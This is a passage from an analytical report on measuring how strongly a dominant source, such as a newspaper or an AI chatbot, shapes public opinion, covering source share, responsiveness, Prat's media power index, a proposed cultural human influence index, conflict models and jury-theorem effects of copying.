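A measure can distinguish a public that has rallied to a dominant source from one that has united against it only if the measure includes the source's position. The source share and the distance to the source both do. They describe how close people are to the source, but showing whether the source caused that closeness requires other data.

### Source share and distance

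The source share, *S_M*, is the fraction of people who hold exactly the source's position. The distance to the source, *D*, is the average gap between people's positions and the source's:

$$S_M = q_M, \qquad D = \sum_k q_k\,|x_k - x_M|$$

Here *x_M* is the source's position and *q_M* is the fraction of people who share it. In the test populations the source is at 1. In Spread, 20 people are at the source, so *S_M* is 0.20, and the five gaps (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0) average to a *D* of 0.50. In Two camps, half the people are at the source and half are at the opposite end of the scale, so both measures are 0.50. In With the source, 90 people are at the source and ten are 0.25 away, so *S_M* is 0.90 and *D* is 0.025. In Against the source, nobody shares the source's position, so *S_M* is 0, and *D* is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.975.

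| Measure | Spread | Two camps | With the source | Against the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source share, *S_M* | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Distance, *D* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| *D* if the source were at 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.475 |

Both measures clearly separate the last two publics. Only *S_M* distinguishes "Spread" from "Two camps", but it depends heavily on the answer scale. If a finer scale split the 90 people in "With the source" evenly between 0.9 and 1, *S_M* would drop from 0.90 to 0.45, while *D* would rise by only 0.045.

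In the bottom row of the table, *D* separates the two lopsided publics only because the source is at one end of the scale. If the source were neutral, both publics would be 0.475 away from it, in opposite directions. A modeller with a moderate source should therefore also record the signed difference, which is the public's mean minus the source's position (+0.475 and −0.475 here). If an AI system gives different answers to different users, the calculation should use the answer each person received as that person's *x_M*.

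### Why closeness does not prove influence

A chatbot can agree with the public without having influenced anyone. If a company trained one to give the most common answer in opinion polls, it would agree with more people than any rival could on the day of its release. Real training is less direct, but language models do learn from text that people wrote, so they agree with people to some extent from the start. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) points out that certain languages, regions and social groups dominate this text. A model may therefore start out close to some publics and far from others. Its output then enters the training data of later models, so after a few years models and the public may be influencing each other.

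The best-known evidence that sources follow their audiences comes from newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, looked for phrases that one party in the US Congress used much more than the other in 2005. Republicans, for example, said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro then counted these phrases in the news coverage of 433 American dailies and scored each paper by which party's language it resembled. Differences in readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in slant. The owner's identity explained about 4%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and papers with the same owner still differed in slant in line with their readers' politics.

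The correlation between slant and readers' politics could also arise because papers shape their readers. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used local church attendance, which predicts political views but is unlikely to depend on the local newspaper. The correlation remained. They conclude that newspapers' effects on beliefs account for only a small part of the political differences between places. Their result is also about local papers, which depended on local buyers, and Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove that kind of dependence. A source that follows its audience because it needs the audience is evidence of human influence over culture, but *D* would be just as small if the audience were following the source.

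People also choose sources that already agree with them. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that, within a single newspaper market, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in more Republican postcodes. Computing *D* only for a source's users is therefore risky. If only the 50 people at 1 in Two camps use the source, the distance is zero among users and 0.50 for the whole public, even if the source has changed no one's mind.

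### Splitting a change in distance

Following *D* over time helps, provided that one records both positions. Suppose the public's mean goes from 0.60 to 0.62 while the source goes from 0.80 to 0.70. As long as nobody is beyond the source on the scale, *D* is simply the gap between the two, and it shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. The convergence of 0.12 has two parts:

$$0.12 = \underbrace{(0.62 - 0.60)}_{\text{public}} + \underbrace{(0.80 - 0.70)}_{\text{source}}$$

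The distance *D* fell by 60%, and five sixths of that fall came from the source moving toward the public. A chart of *D* alone would make it look as if the public had come under the source's influence.

This split is arithmetic and doesn't explain why the source or the public moved. The company behind the source may have changed its position because users complained, and the public may have moved 0.02 in response to events unrelated to the source. The source may also have influenced the public even though the public moved up while the source moved down. For example, if the public would have reached 0.64 had the source stayed at 0.80, the source's move made the public's mean 0.02 lower than it would otherwise have been.

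### Responsiveness and the copying model

Responsiveness, *r*, is how far average opinion moves, per unit, because the source has moved:

$$r = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{source moves}} - \bar{x}_{\text{source stays}}}{\text{change in } x_M}$$

With the numbers just given, *r* is (0.62 − 0.64)/(0.70 − 0.80) = 0.2. Nobody observes the 0.64, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from people whom the source didn't reach.

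A small model shows why a single survey can't provide *r*. Each person copies the source with probability *r* and otherwise decides alone. There are two possible opinions, Yes and No, and a fraction *p* of those who decide alone choose Yes. The total share of Yes is then

$$Y = r + (1-r)\,p \quad \text{if the source is on Yes}$$

$$Y = (1-r)\,p \quad \text{if the source is on No}$$

The difference between the two lines is *r*, whatever the value of *p*. Now suppose the source is on Yes and a poll finds 65% Yes and 35% No. Many combinations of *r* and *p* produce that result, and they predict very different things if the source changes sides:

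| Copy the source, *r* | Yes among the rest, *p* | Yes now | Yes after the source switches to No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 65% | 15% |
| 0.65 | 0 | 65% | 0% |

In the first row, an independent public happens to lean towards Yes. In the second, an evenly divided public partly follows the source, and its majority switches when the source switches. Entropy, the largest share, ER, *S_M* and *D* are the same in all four rows before the switch.

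The poll does set an upper limit on *r*, which can't be larger than *S_M* in this model. For the test populations, the limits are 0.20 for Spread, 0.50 for Two camps, 0.90 for With the source and 0 for Against the source. The limit of 0 rules out copying, but the source may still have influence, since people may adopt a position because a source they distrust opposes it. The copying model leaves out that reaction, which would make *r* negative.

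The estimate of influence also depends on what the source is compared with. In the second row, 30 people out of 100 copy the source, but half of them would have chosen Yes anyway. The source therefore adds 15 percentage points to Yes compared with having no source, and 30 compared with having a source that favors No. Both are valid measures of the source's influence, so a study has to specify which one it estimates.

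On a numerical scale the same model gives

$$\bar{x} = r\,x_M + (1-r)\,\mu$$

where *μ* is the average position of people who decide alone. This makes *r* a convenient coefficient for a coupled model, though a simplified one. Real people differ in how readily they follow a source, they often move only part of the way, and they pass opinions on to friends who never use it. An estimate of *r* therefore depends on how long researchers wait before measuring, because indirect effects take time.

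Estimating *r* requires a source that changes its position for reasons other than a change in its audience's opinions. In *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media*, Ladd and Lenz (2009) used such a case, in which several British newspapers switched their support to Labour before the 1997 general election. They compared readers of those papers with similar people who didn't read them.

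### Attention share and media power

Natural experiments like this are rare. Data on which sources people use are easier to get, and they show how much influence a source could have under pessimistic assumptions. The key quantity is the attention share, *a*, the average fraction of people's information that comes from one source. If we assume that a person who follows four sources divides attention equally among them, each source has a share of one quarter.

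Kennedy and Prat, in *Where do people get their news?*, show how attention share differs from audience size. In their example, one third of the public watches only the channel TV1, another third follows a second channel and a newspaper, and the last third follows another newspaper and two websites. Each of the six outlets reaches one third of the public, but the attention share is 1/3 for TV1, 1/6 for each outlet in the second group and 1/9 for each in the last, because TV1's viewers follow no other outlet.

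The economist Andrea Prat turned attention share into a measure of political power. Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, a paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2018, defines the power of a media organisation as its ability to make voters elect someone they would not elect if reporting were unbiased. Suppose candidates A and B are running, and B would get a share *s* of the votes with unbiased news. Now one source uses all its coverage to promote A. In the simplest version of the model, this wins over a fraction *a* of the electorate, so B's share falls to (1 − *a*)*s*. This is the copying model with *r* equal to *a*. The best candidate the source can defeat is the one whom it brings down to exactly half the votes:

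$$(1-a)\,s = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{1}{2(1-a)}$$

Without the source's bias, B would have led by *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1. Substituting *s* gives the power index:

$$\pi = 2s - 1 = \frac{1}{1-a} - 1 = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

With *a* = 0.1, *s* is 0.556 and the index is 0.111, so the source could turn a lead of about 11 percentage points into a tie. With *a* = 0.2, *s* is 0.625 and the index is 0.25. Doubling the attention share therefore more than doubles the power, and at *a* = 0.5 the source could elect anyone. (The fraction of all voters who change sides is half the index, or 12.5% when *a* is 0.2.)

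If only a fraction *ν* of voters are naive (they take the news at face value) and the rest are immune, *r* falls to *νa* and the index to *νa*/(1 − *νa*). A source with an attention share of 0.2 has a power of 0.111 when half of voters are naive, the same as a source with a share of 0.1 when all of them are.

The full index deliberately assumes the worst about almost everything:

- Voters don't suspect the source of bias and don't correct for it.
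- They keep following the source after it becomes biased.
- The owner wants only to win the election, and doesn't care about profit or reputation.
- Other sources neither change their coverage nor push in the opposite direction.
- Voters can't tell how many stories the source has left out.

These assumptions make *a*/(1 − *a*) much larger than the influence one should normally expect. But influence can still exceed it, although Kennedy and Prat describe it as the worst case. In Prat's derivation, the formula holds when each voter remembers only one news item, and voters who remember a different number can be more vulnerable.

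To see why, suppose voters follow three sources, one of them biased. The two honest sources report 60% of their stories in B's favour and the biased source reports none, so 40% of all stories favour B. If each voter remembers one story, 40% choose B. If each remembers hundreds, they all notice that most stories favour A and vote for A. Better memory can also protect voters from the biased source. If the honest sources had reported 80% of their stories in B's favour, 53% of all stories would favour B, and every voter with a long memory would choose B.

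Prat's full index assumes whichever amount of memory is worse for each group of voters. In an invented example with seven outlets, a website with an attention share of 0.15 scores 0.18 on the simple formula and 0.50 on the full index. For actual American media, the full index is roughly twice the simple one, but the ranking of organisations hardly changes. The simple formula is therefore adequate for comparing sources, but not for guaranteeing that a source's power stays below some limit.

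When Prat instead calibrates the model to measured effects on voting, with 91% of voters immune, power falls by about a factor of ten. For *a* = 0.2 and 9% naive voters, the formula gives 0.018. The same attention share is compatible with a swing of two points or of more than twenty, depending on *ν*, which cannot be estimated from data on media use.

### Results for 36 countries

Kennedy and Prat computed the simple index from an online survey that YouGov ran in January and February 2017 for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. It asked more than 72,000 people in 36 countries which news sources they had used in the past week. Kennedy and Prat, who published their results in 2019, combined outlets with a common owner. Some of the leading organisations were:

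| Country | Organisation | Reach | Attention share | Power if all voters are naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | BBC | 0.79 | 0.251 | 0.336 |
| Singapore | MediaCorp | 0.83 | 0.224 | 0.288 |
| Austria | ORF | 0.86 | 0.216 | 0.276 |
| Switzerland | Tamedia | 0.80 | 0.213 | 0.270 |
| Brazil (urban) | Globo | 0.77 | 0.162 | 0.193 |
| Germany | ARD | 0.60 | 0.116 | 0.132 |
| Japan | NHK | 0.59 | 0.110 | 0.124 |
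| United States | News Corp | 0.46 | 0.104 | 0.116 |
| France | TF1 | 0.51 | 0.086 | 0.094 |

In the average country, the leading organisation had an attention share of about 12% and a power of about 15%. The paper's introduction gives the BBC an attention share of 34%, but that figure is its power. Facebook reached more Americans than News Corp (52% compared with 46%) but had about half the power because its users followed more sources. The paper ranks Naver in Taiwan above the BBC, with a power of 35.4%. Naver is a South Korean company, and its row for Korea shows an attention share of 16.8% with a reach of 2.8%, which is impossible, so it seems best to ignore Naver's rows for both countries.

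The BBC's 0.336 means it could overturn a lead of almost 34 points if every voter were naive. If only about 8% of voters were naive, it could still move 1% of the vote from one side to the other, enough to decide a close election. These figures are not evidence that the BBC tries to swing elections.

The figures also depend a good deal on the survey and how it is weighted. A face-to-face survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator, gave the BBC a power of 0.65 in 2016. Slides that Kennedy and Prat presented in April 2018 show News Corp at 0.116 without survey weights and 0.184 with them, and Tamedia at 0.270 without and 0.404 with. Weighting thus changes the levels by half or more. The published paper describes the choice of weighting as unimportant, which is fair only for the rankings at the top.

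Readers can easily mistake such a ceiling for a measurement. In *Who Controls the Votes?*, Kurczy (2018) recalls that Prat said months before the 2016 US election that Donald Trump, then 11 points behind, could still win because Fox News could swing about 12 points. Trump's win doesn't show that Fox closed the gap, since the 12-point figure assumed an entirely naive audience and the polls could have moved for many other reasons.

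If a chatbot summarises a BBC report, a modeller applying attention share has to decide how much of the reader's attention belongs to the chatbot and how much to the BBC. Kennedy and Prat faced a similar decision with Google News, which produces no stories of its own. They counted it as an independent source because it could favour some stories by changing its algorithm. The division between the chatbot and the BBC should depend on which of them could change what the reader ends up believing.

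### The Cultural Human Influence Index

In *Memetic Capture*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Sahoo proposes a broader indicator. The Cultural Human Influence Index is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

$$\text{C-HII} = w_p\pi_p + w_s\pi_s + w_r\pi_r + w_d\pi_d$$

The production score *π_p* is 1 minus the AI-made share of the content people spend time on, averaged over fields such as music and news. The selection score *π_s* is the share of decisions about what to distribute that a person can meaningfully override. The participation score *π_r* is the share of social interaction time that people spend with other people rather than AI. Despite its subscript, it does not measure responsiveness. The diversity score *π_d* is the entropy of AI-generated culture divided by the entropy of human-made culture, capped at 1.

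Citizens' assemblies would choose the weights in each country. A fall of more than a set amount in any one score within a year would trigger a regulatory review. Sahoo gives no values for any actual country, so this example uses an invented one with scores of 0.70, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90. With equal weights, the index is 0.725. If the assembly puts 70% of the weight on diversity and 10% on each of the others, it is 0.83, and with 70% on selection it is 0.59. There are good democratic reasons to let citizens choose the weights, but differences between countries would then reflect their assemblies' choices as much as their cultures. The review of individual scores is more useful because it doesn't depend on the weights.

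The more serious problem for a model of public opinion is that the index doesn't include people's opinions. Suppose the source in the copying model is a popular AI system, with *r* = 0.3. When the system switches sides, support for the policy drops from 65% to 35%, but all four scores in the index can stay the same. People can spend as much time as before with AI and with AI-made content, and human editors can keep the same powers. The system's output can also stay as diverse, because entropy doesn't depend on which view is more common.

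This weakens Sahoo's argument that harmful cultural change could not spread undetected for longer than the review period. The argument assumes accurate measurement, but here the change would go unnoticed even if the measurements were accurate. Sahoo acknowledges a separate weakness in the diversity score. If AI also makes human culture more uniform, the denominator falls, and the score can stay at 1 while both kinds of culture lose variety.

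The index is still a reasonable summary of exposure to AI. Its production score is close to an attention share, so a modeller could use it as an estimate of *a*. Estimating *r* from *a* would require evidence about how people respond.

### AI use and loss of influence

More exposure may not mean less human influence. An online post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that many proposed metrics don't separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may be getting more of what they want. The C-HII has this problem. A songwriter who uses AI to finish a song she couldn't otherwise have recorded may lower the production score, just as an automated playlist of machine-made songs does.

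The post suggests adding evidence about how people use the technology. Researchers could interview users, ask whether they feel disempowered, or test whether users can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more control than one who picks the best of several pictures that an AI system happened to generate. Self-reports may miss disempowerment, however. Sahoo argues that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge their own situation, so those whose values have shifted may not feel any loss. If so, the absence of complaints can't count for or against the theory. Researchers can measure responsiveness whether or not people notice the influence.

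The post also suggests testing whether people rubber-stamp AI decisions, by giving them cases they ought to reject and counting how many they approve. The same set-up can estimate *r*. Suppose officials review test applications, each with a randomly assigned AI recommendation. If they approve 95% of the applications the AI recommends approving and 15% of those it recommends rejecting, *r* is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80.

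A high *r* doesn't always mean a loss of influence either, because it can be sensible to follow advice that is usually right, as most patients do with their doctors. Responses to the planted errors are therefore worth examining separately. Officials who follow the system on borderline cases still have a say in the outcome if they catch its serious mistakes. If they approve those too, they have in effect handed over the decision. One reply to the post adds that oversight can fail even when people could spot the error, for instance because they fear legal liability if they respond, and a test of whether they flag planted cases would miss this.

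## Matching the measure to the mechanism

Parliaments, firms and protest movements respond to different features of public opinion, so the right measure depends on which response a model describes. The safest way to find that measure is to write down what individuals do, add up their actions, and see which combination of the fractions *q₁* to *q₅* appears in the total.

### When an aggregate can stand in for its parts

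Only individuals vote, buy and protest, but a model can treat an aggregate such as entropy or average opinion as a cause if changing it has the same effect on the outcome however the change comes about. In a referendum, for example, a law with 60% of the vote passes regardless of who voted for it. In a parliamentary election with districts, the same 60% could produce different majorities depending on where those voters live, so the national share would not be enough to determine the outcome.

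Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate the problem with total cholesterol, which combines two types. In their example, LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

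They assume that 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. An observational study would then find heart disease in 61% of people with medium total cholesterol. But a drug that brings someone to a medium total would give them a risk of either 10% or 80%, depending on which type it changes. A randomised trial of a single drug would find one of these two figures, with no evidence of the other in its data. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes this problem in real research, where some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol lowered heart disease and others found the opposite.

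Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that both ways of reaching a medium total carry the same risk of heart disease, 0.3. Total cholesterol now works as a cause of heart disease, but it still fails for another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone. Whether an aggregate is adequate therefore depends on the outcome being studied.

For opinion, the condition is that some function *G* satisfies

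$$\text{outcome}(q_1,\dots,q_5) = G\big(\phi(q_1,\dots,q_5)\big)$$

so that any two publics with the same value of *X* = *φ* produce the same outcome. Entropy fails this for a referendum on the AI statement, since With the source and Against the source have the same entropy but opposite results. The distance *D* fails for a different outcome, the source's control over policy, because it also falls when the source moves towards the public.

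Few social variables may meet the condition exactly. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) doubts that one can usually find a valid version of it for the large-scale variables people discuss in real life. A less demanding approach, in line with *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), is to specify how a change in the aggregate spreads over its components. For example, a modeller could say that entropy falls because a recommendation system drives out rare views, and claim an effect only for falls of that kind.

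### The Esteban–Ray conflict game

Research on social conflict offers the best precedent for deriving a measure from a mechanism. Economists had tried inequality, fractionalization and polarization as predictors of conflict and kept whichever fitted the data. In *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization*, Esteban and Ray (2011) instead started from a game-theoretic model and worked out which measures appear in its solution.

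In the game, *m* groups with population shares *qᵢ* fight over a budget. A fraction *λ* of the budget pays for public goods that everybody receives, but the winning group chooses their content, such as the language of schooling or the rules of a state religion. The winners divide the rest of the budget among themselves. Each person decides how much effort to put into the fight, with each extra unit of effort more burdensome than the last. A group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Cohesion, *c*, ranges from 0, where people consider only their own payoff, to 1, where they act for the group as a whole.

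Suppose group *j* wins instead of group *i*. On the public part, each member of *i* loses *λδᵢⱼ*, where *δᵢⱼ* is how much worse *j*'s preferred public goods are for them than their own. On the private part, each loses (1 − *λ*)/*qᵢ*, because a small group would have had fewer people to share the prize with. In a large population, cohesion multiplies these losses by *c qᵢ*, since a member of a bigger group is acting for more people. If each group's chance of winning roughly equals its population share, and the cost of effort is quadratic, then total effort per person, *T*, satisfies

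$$T^2 \approx \sum_i \sum_{j\neq i} q_i q_j \cdot c\,q_i\left[\lambda\delta_{ij} + \frac{1-\lambda}{q_i}\right] = c\,\big[\lambda P_{ER} + (1-\lambda)F\big]$$

*F* is fractionalization, and *P_ER* is the Esteban–Ray index with exponent 1, before it is scaled to a maximum of 1. The extra factor *qᵢ* remains in the public part, which gives polarization, but cancels against the 1/*qᵢ* in the private part, which leaves fractionalization. Distances between groups matter only for the public part because someone who misses out on money loses the same amount whoever gets it.

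The full result has one more term, which matters only in small populations:

$$\frac{1-c}{N}\big[(1-\lambda)(m-1) + \lambda G\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of people and *G* is the Gini coefficient, the average distance between two random people (measured by the same losses *δᵢⱼ*, not by income). The term comes from purely selfish effort and disappears in a large population because one person's contribution hardly changes anyone's chance of winning. Without cohesion, a large society in this model therefore has practically no conflict, however divided its opinions.

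Two equal groups and ten equal groups show how much the stakes matter. If all distances between groups are 1 and cohesion is complete, the results are:

| | Two equal groups | Ten equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fractionalization, *F* | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Polarization, *P_ER* | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| *T*² if all stakes are private | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| *T*² if half are public | 0.375 | 0.495 |
| *T*² if all are public | 0.25 | 0.09 |

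Ten groups fight harder than two when the stakes are money, but less hard once public goods make up more than about 71% of the stakes. Neither fractionalization nor polarization is an adequate measure alone unless the stakes are entirely of one kind. Within the game, a weighted sum of the two is adequate as long as *λ* and *c* stay fixed. If an AI system helped groups to organise, *c* would rise and conflict would grow without any change in the distribution of opinion.

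The formula is exact when groups are equal in size and equally far apart, as in the table, but in general it is an approximation. Esteban and Ray simulated societies of five groups and found correlations of about 0.99 between the exact and approximate values of *T*² when the stakes were private. The correlation fell to 0.88 when the stakes were entirely public and all groups were equally far apart.

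The theorem also assumes that a conflict is under way, so it can't predict when one will start. Esteban and Ray note that knowing how damaging open conflict would be may deter people from starting it. Nor does the theorem identify which divisions people will organise around, such as religion, party or attitudes to AI. Whether real conflicts follow the formula has to be tested empirically.

### When government follows opinion

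Suppose first that a government does whatever most people want. Under this assumption, the share of people in favour is enough to predict the outcome. A disempowerment model also has to represent who determines that share, and the relevant quantity for this is the source's responsiveness, *r*.

In the copying model, the source can choose the winning side whenever

$$\frac{0.5-r}{1-r} < p < \frac{0.5}{1-r}$$

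with *p* the share of Yes among people who decide alone. At *r* = 0.1, it can do so if *p* is between 44% and 56%, and at *r* = 0.3, if *p* is between 29% and 71%. This follows directly from the model. That governments follow majorities is an assumption, and a strong one.

Copying also reduces the amount of independent judgment in a vote. To see by how much, suppose the source and each person who decides alone have the same probability *p* of choosing Yes, independently of one another. Two votes are then linked only if both voters copy the source, which happens with probability *r*². Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that the correlation between any two votes is exactly *r*². The variance of the average of *n* votes is therefore

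$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r^2\big]$$

Independent votes would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary just as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r^2}$$

At *r* = 0.1, 1,000 voters are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and at *r* = 0.3, to about 11. Adding voters hardly raises this number because it can't exceed 1/*r*², so at *r* = 0.1 even fifty million voters are equivalent to only about 100 independent ones.

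This is a statement about variance, and it is easy to read too much into it. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, the effective number describes how sharply the vote share concentrates. Shared errors limit the accuracy of a large majority only if they can push voters below an even chance of being right. Suppose that one answer is correct and that people who decide alone find it 60% of the time. When the source is wrong, the share of correct votes is (1 − *r*) × 0.6, which is 54% at *r* = 0.1 and 42% at *r* = 0.3. In the first case a large electorate outvotes the source's error, and in the second it adopts the error. The dividing line is

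$$r^* = 1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

or about 0.17 when *p* is 0.6, which agrees with the threshold that Karge uses for two alternatives.

So if the source is also right 60% of the time, 1,000 voters with *r* = 0.1 reach the correct decision about 99.8% of the time, compared with 97% for 91 independent voters. With *r* = 0.3 they do so about 60% of the time, compared with 75% for 11 independent voters. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews earlier work that makes the general point that how often the majority is right depends on more than voters' accuracy and the correlation between pairs of votes. A modeller who cares about good decisions should therefore compare *r* with *r**, and use *n_eff* only to measure lost independence.

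Using several AI systems restores independence only if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, and the same formula, with 0.39 in place of *r*², gives 2.2 effective votes. The models' majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The study tested models, not human voters, but voters might take advice from systems like these. Agreement among such advisers is weaker evidence than it looks. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong on about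 one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.5 in the simulation's underlying model, all 14 are wrong on about 1.5% of questions.

### Copying an accurate source

One objection is that people *should* copy a source that knows more than they do. Someone who is right 60% of the time alone will be right 69% of the time if, 30% of the time, they instead copy a source that is right 90% of the time. The correlation between votes also shrinks as the source becomes more reliable. In Karge's general formula, the covariance of two votes is *r*² times the variance of the source's choice, which is zero if the source is always right.

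The effect on a large electorate is different. Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, if voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as their number grows. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, added an opinion leader whom voters may copy, and even a single very influential source then limits the accuracy of an electorate of any size. With people who are right 60% of the time alone, the copying model gives:

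| *r* | One person's accuracy, source right 90% of the time | Large majority's accuracy, same source | Large majority's accuracy if the source drops to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 0.1 | 63% | near 100% | near 100% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 90% | 60% |

In the bottom row, copying makes each individual more accurate but the electorate less accurate. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) describes a similar paradox, in which the jury theorem can fail when the leader's opinions are reliable.

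The more important reply, shown in the last column, is that once *r* is above *r**, voters can no longer overrule the source when it is wrong. The electorate is then exactly as accurate as the source, so if a new owner or a faulty update makes the source less accurate, the electorate's accuracy falls by the same amount. At *r* = 0.1, the electorate's accuracy would barely change.

The objection holds where people do badly alone. If each person is right only 45% of the time, a large independent majority is nearly always wrong, and copying the source that is right 90% of the time with probability 0.3 raises the majority's accuracy to 90%. This may be worthwhile on technical questions where misconceptions are widespread, though people give up the ability to correct the source. The jury theorem doesn't apply to the many political questions that have no correct answer, but *r* still measures how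 much the source determines the decision.

The simple model ignores that people also copy one another. In Braha and de Aguiar's model, voters pick up opinions from committed leaders and from each other, and this discussion makes the majority less accurate than if everyone listened only to the leaders. The majority is least accurate in networks with a few very well-connected people, because those people become secondary opinion leaders. A small direct *r* is therefore less reassuring in a society where the source's users are also the people everyone else listens to.

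### When people must unite to resist

A government that doesn't follow opinion may still give way if enough people refuse to cooperate. Polarization seems to be the relevant feature here, but only if it is measured on the right question. Suppose a government plans to replace most officials with AI and would back down if 60% of the population refused to cooperate. Polarization on the plan itself wouldn't show whether that many people would refuse, since ER is the same whether the public is united against the plan or behind it.

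Division over other things can stop a willing public from acting together. Imagine that all 100 people oppose the plan but belong to two hostile parties of 50. Each party joins a common refusal only if it fears the plan more than strengthening its rival. If both join, 100% refuse. If neither trusts the other, the largest group that can act together is 50%, and the plan goes ahead. The result depends on the size of the camps and the distance between them, the two inputs to ER. The distance should be based on hostility between the parties rather than on opinions about AI.

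The conflict theorem supports part of this argument by showing that, when the stakes are public and groups are cohesive, polarization increases the effort camps spend fighting each other. The further claim that this takes effort away from joint resistance is a conjecture. A shared enemy might also bring the camps together, in which case the threat would affect the same hostility that hinders resistance to it.

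It is also unclear which polarization measure fits best. Ten mutually hostile groups of ten people would find it even harder to reach 60% than two groups of 50. The average distance between people is accordingly higher for the ten groups (0.90, against 0.50 for the two), but ER is lower (0.36 against 1.00). In support of ER, Esteban and Ray cite the political scientist Donald Horowitz, who argued that where a few large divisions run through a whole society, the centre has little room to placate one group without antagonising another. Many small groups may leave more room for coalitions. Nobody appears to have derived an index from a model of joint resistance to a state or a company, and until someone does, it would be sensible to run a model with both measures.

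Cohesion matters here too. Successful resistance benefits everyone, including those who stay at home, so a person who considers only their own interests has little reason to take part. In a public of 100 people, all 100 could object to the source and do nothing. A survey of opinions would not reveal this, but questions about membership in unions, churches or parties might.

### When society needs alternatives

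Diversity becomes important when a society has to change its mind. Suppose that new evidence shows one of the five positions to be the best and that people adopt it only after meeting somebody who already holds it. Its share *q* then grows at the rate *s q*(1 − *q*), where *s* is the speed of persuasion, and the time it takes to win over half the population is

$$t = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1-q_0}{q_0}$$

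with *q₀* the initial share. A view that 20% of people already hold needs 1.4/*s*, one that 1% hold needs 4.6/*s*, and one that nobody holds never spreads. Losing the last holders of a view therefore does far more damage than a moderate shift between two common ones.

This is some reason to prefer entropy, which is sensitive to rare positions, to the largest share. But even here entropy isn't quite adequate. It is 0.43 in Two camps and 0.20 in With the source, although both publics hold only two of the five positions and would be stuck if one of the other three turned out to be right. If the danger is that options disappear, a modeller should also track how many positions have more than some minimum number of holders.

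The formula for *t* follows from the assumed contact process, but the claim that societies correct their mistakes through such a process is a conjecture. People can also invent new ideas or revive old ones from books, even if no living person believes them. An AI system trained on those books might make forgotten ideas easier to find. Conversely, a view held by many people is of little use if they cannot reach others, and then *s* matters more than *q₀*.

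Diversity of opinion also differs from independence of judgment, though writers on collective decisions sometimes use the same word for both. *Odds Law* defines diversity as errors that are independent after accounting for shared circumstances. If each person separately works out the right answer, the public has low entropy even though everyone judges independently. Entropy is high when a source recommends a different position to each user and every user adopts the one they receive, but nobody is judging independently.

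### Economic routes

The best-known way for people to keep their share of a largely automated economy is to vote for redistribution. As labour income falls, more people should come to want it, and this would be the corrective feedback that Jedlička accuses disempowerment scenarios of ignoring. The adequate aggregate is the share in favour, if a majority is enough to pass the policy. A source that opposes redistribution reduces that share in the copying model to

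$$Y = (1-r)\,p(E)$$

where *p*(*E*) is support among people who decide alone, given human influence over the economy *E*. The factor 1 − *r* also multiplies any change in *p*, so the source weakens the public's reaction as well as lowering its starting point. Suppose that job losses raise *p* from 45% to 65%:

| *r* | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 58.5% |
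| 0.3 | 31.5% | 45.5% |

At *r* = 0.3 support never reaches a majority, although nearly two thirds of those who decide alone want the policy. The damping follows from the model, but the rise in *p* is a conjecture, because people who lose their jobs may blame immigrants or foreign competitors, or may doubt that the state would spend the money well. If the source favoured redistribution, support would be higher, but the reaction to job losses would still be weaker by the same factor.

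Groups may also fight over AI profits directly. If the winners can keep the money for themselves, as with oil revenue, the conflict theorem suggests using fractionalization. The formula then uses the sizes of the groups that would divide the money. These needn't match the shares of people who hold each position on a survey question, so the distribution of opinion may be irrelevant to this kind of conflict.

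The approximation is poor, however, in the case that a disempowerment model would most want to study, a few owners against everybody else. For two groups and a wholly private prize, one can solve the game exactly:

$$T^2 = c\sqrt{q_1 q_2}, \qquad \frac{\text{group 1's chance of winning}}{\text{group 2's chance of winning}} = \sqrt{\frac{q_1}{q_2}}$$

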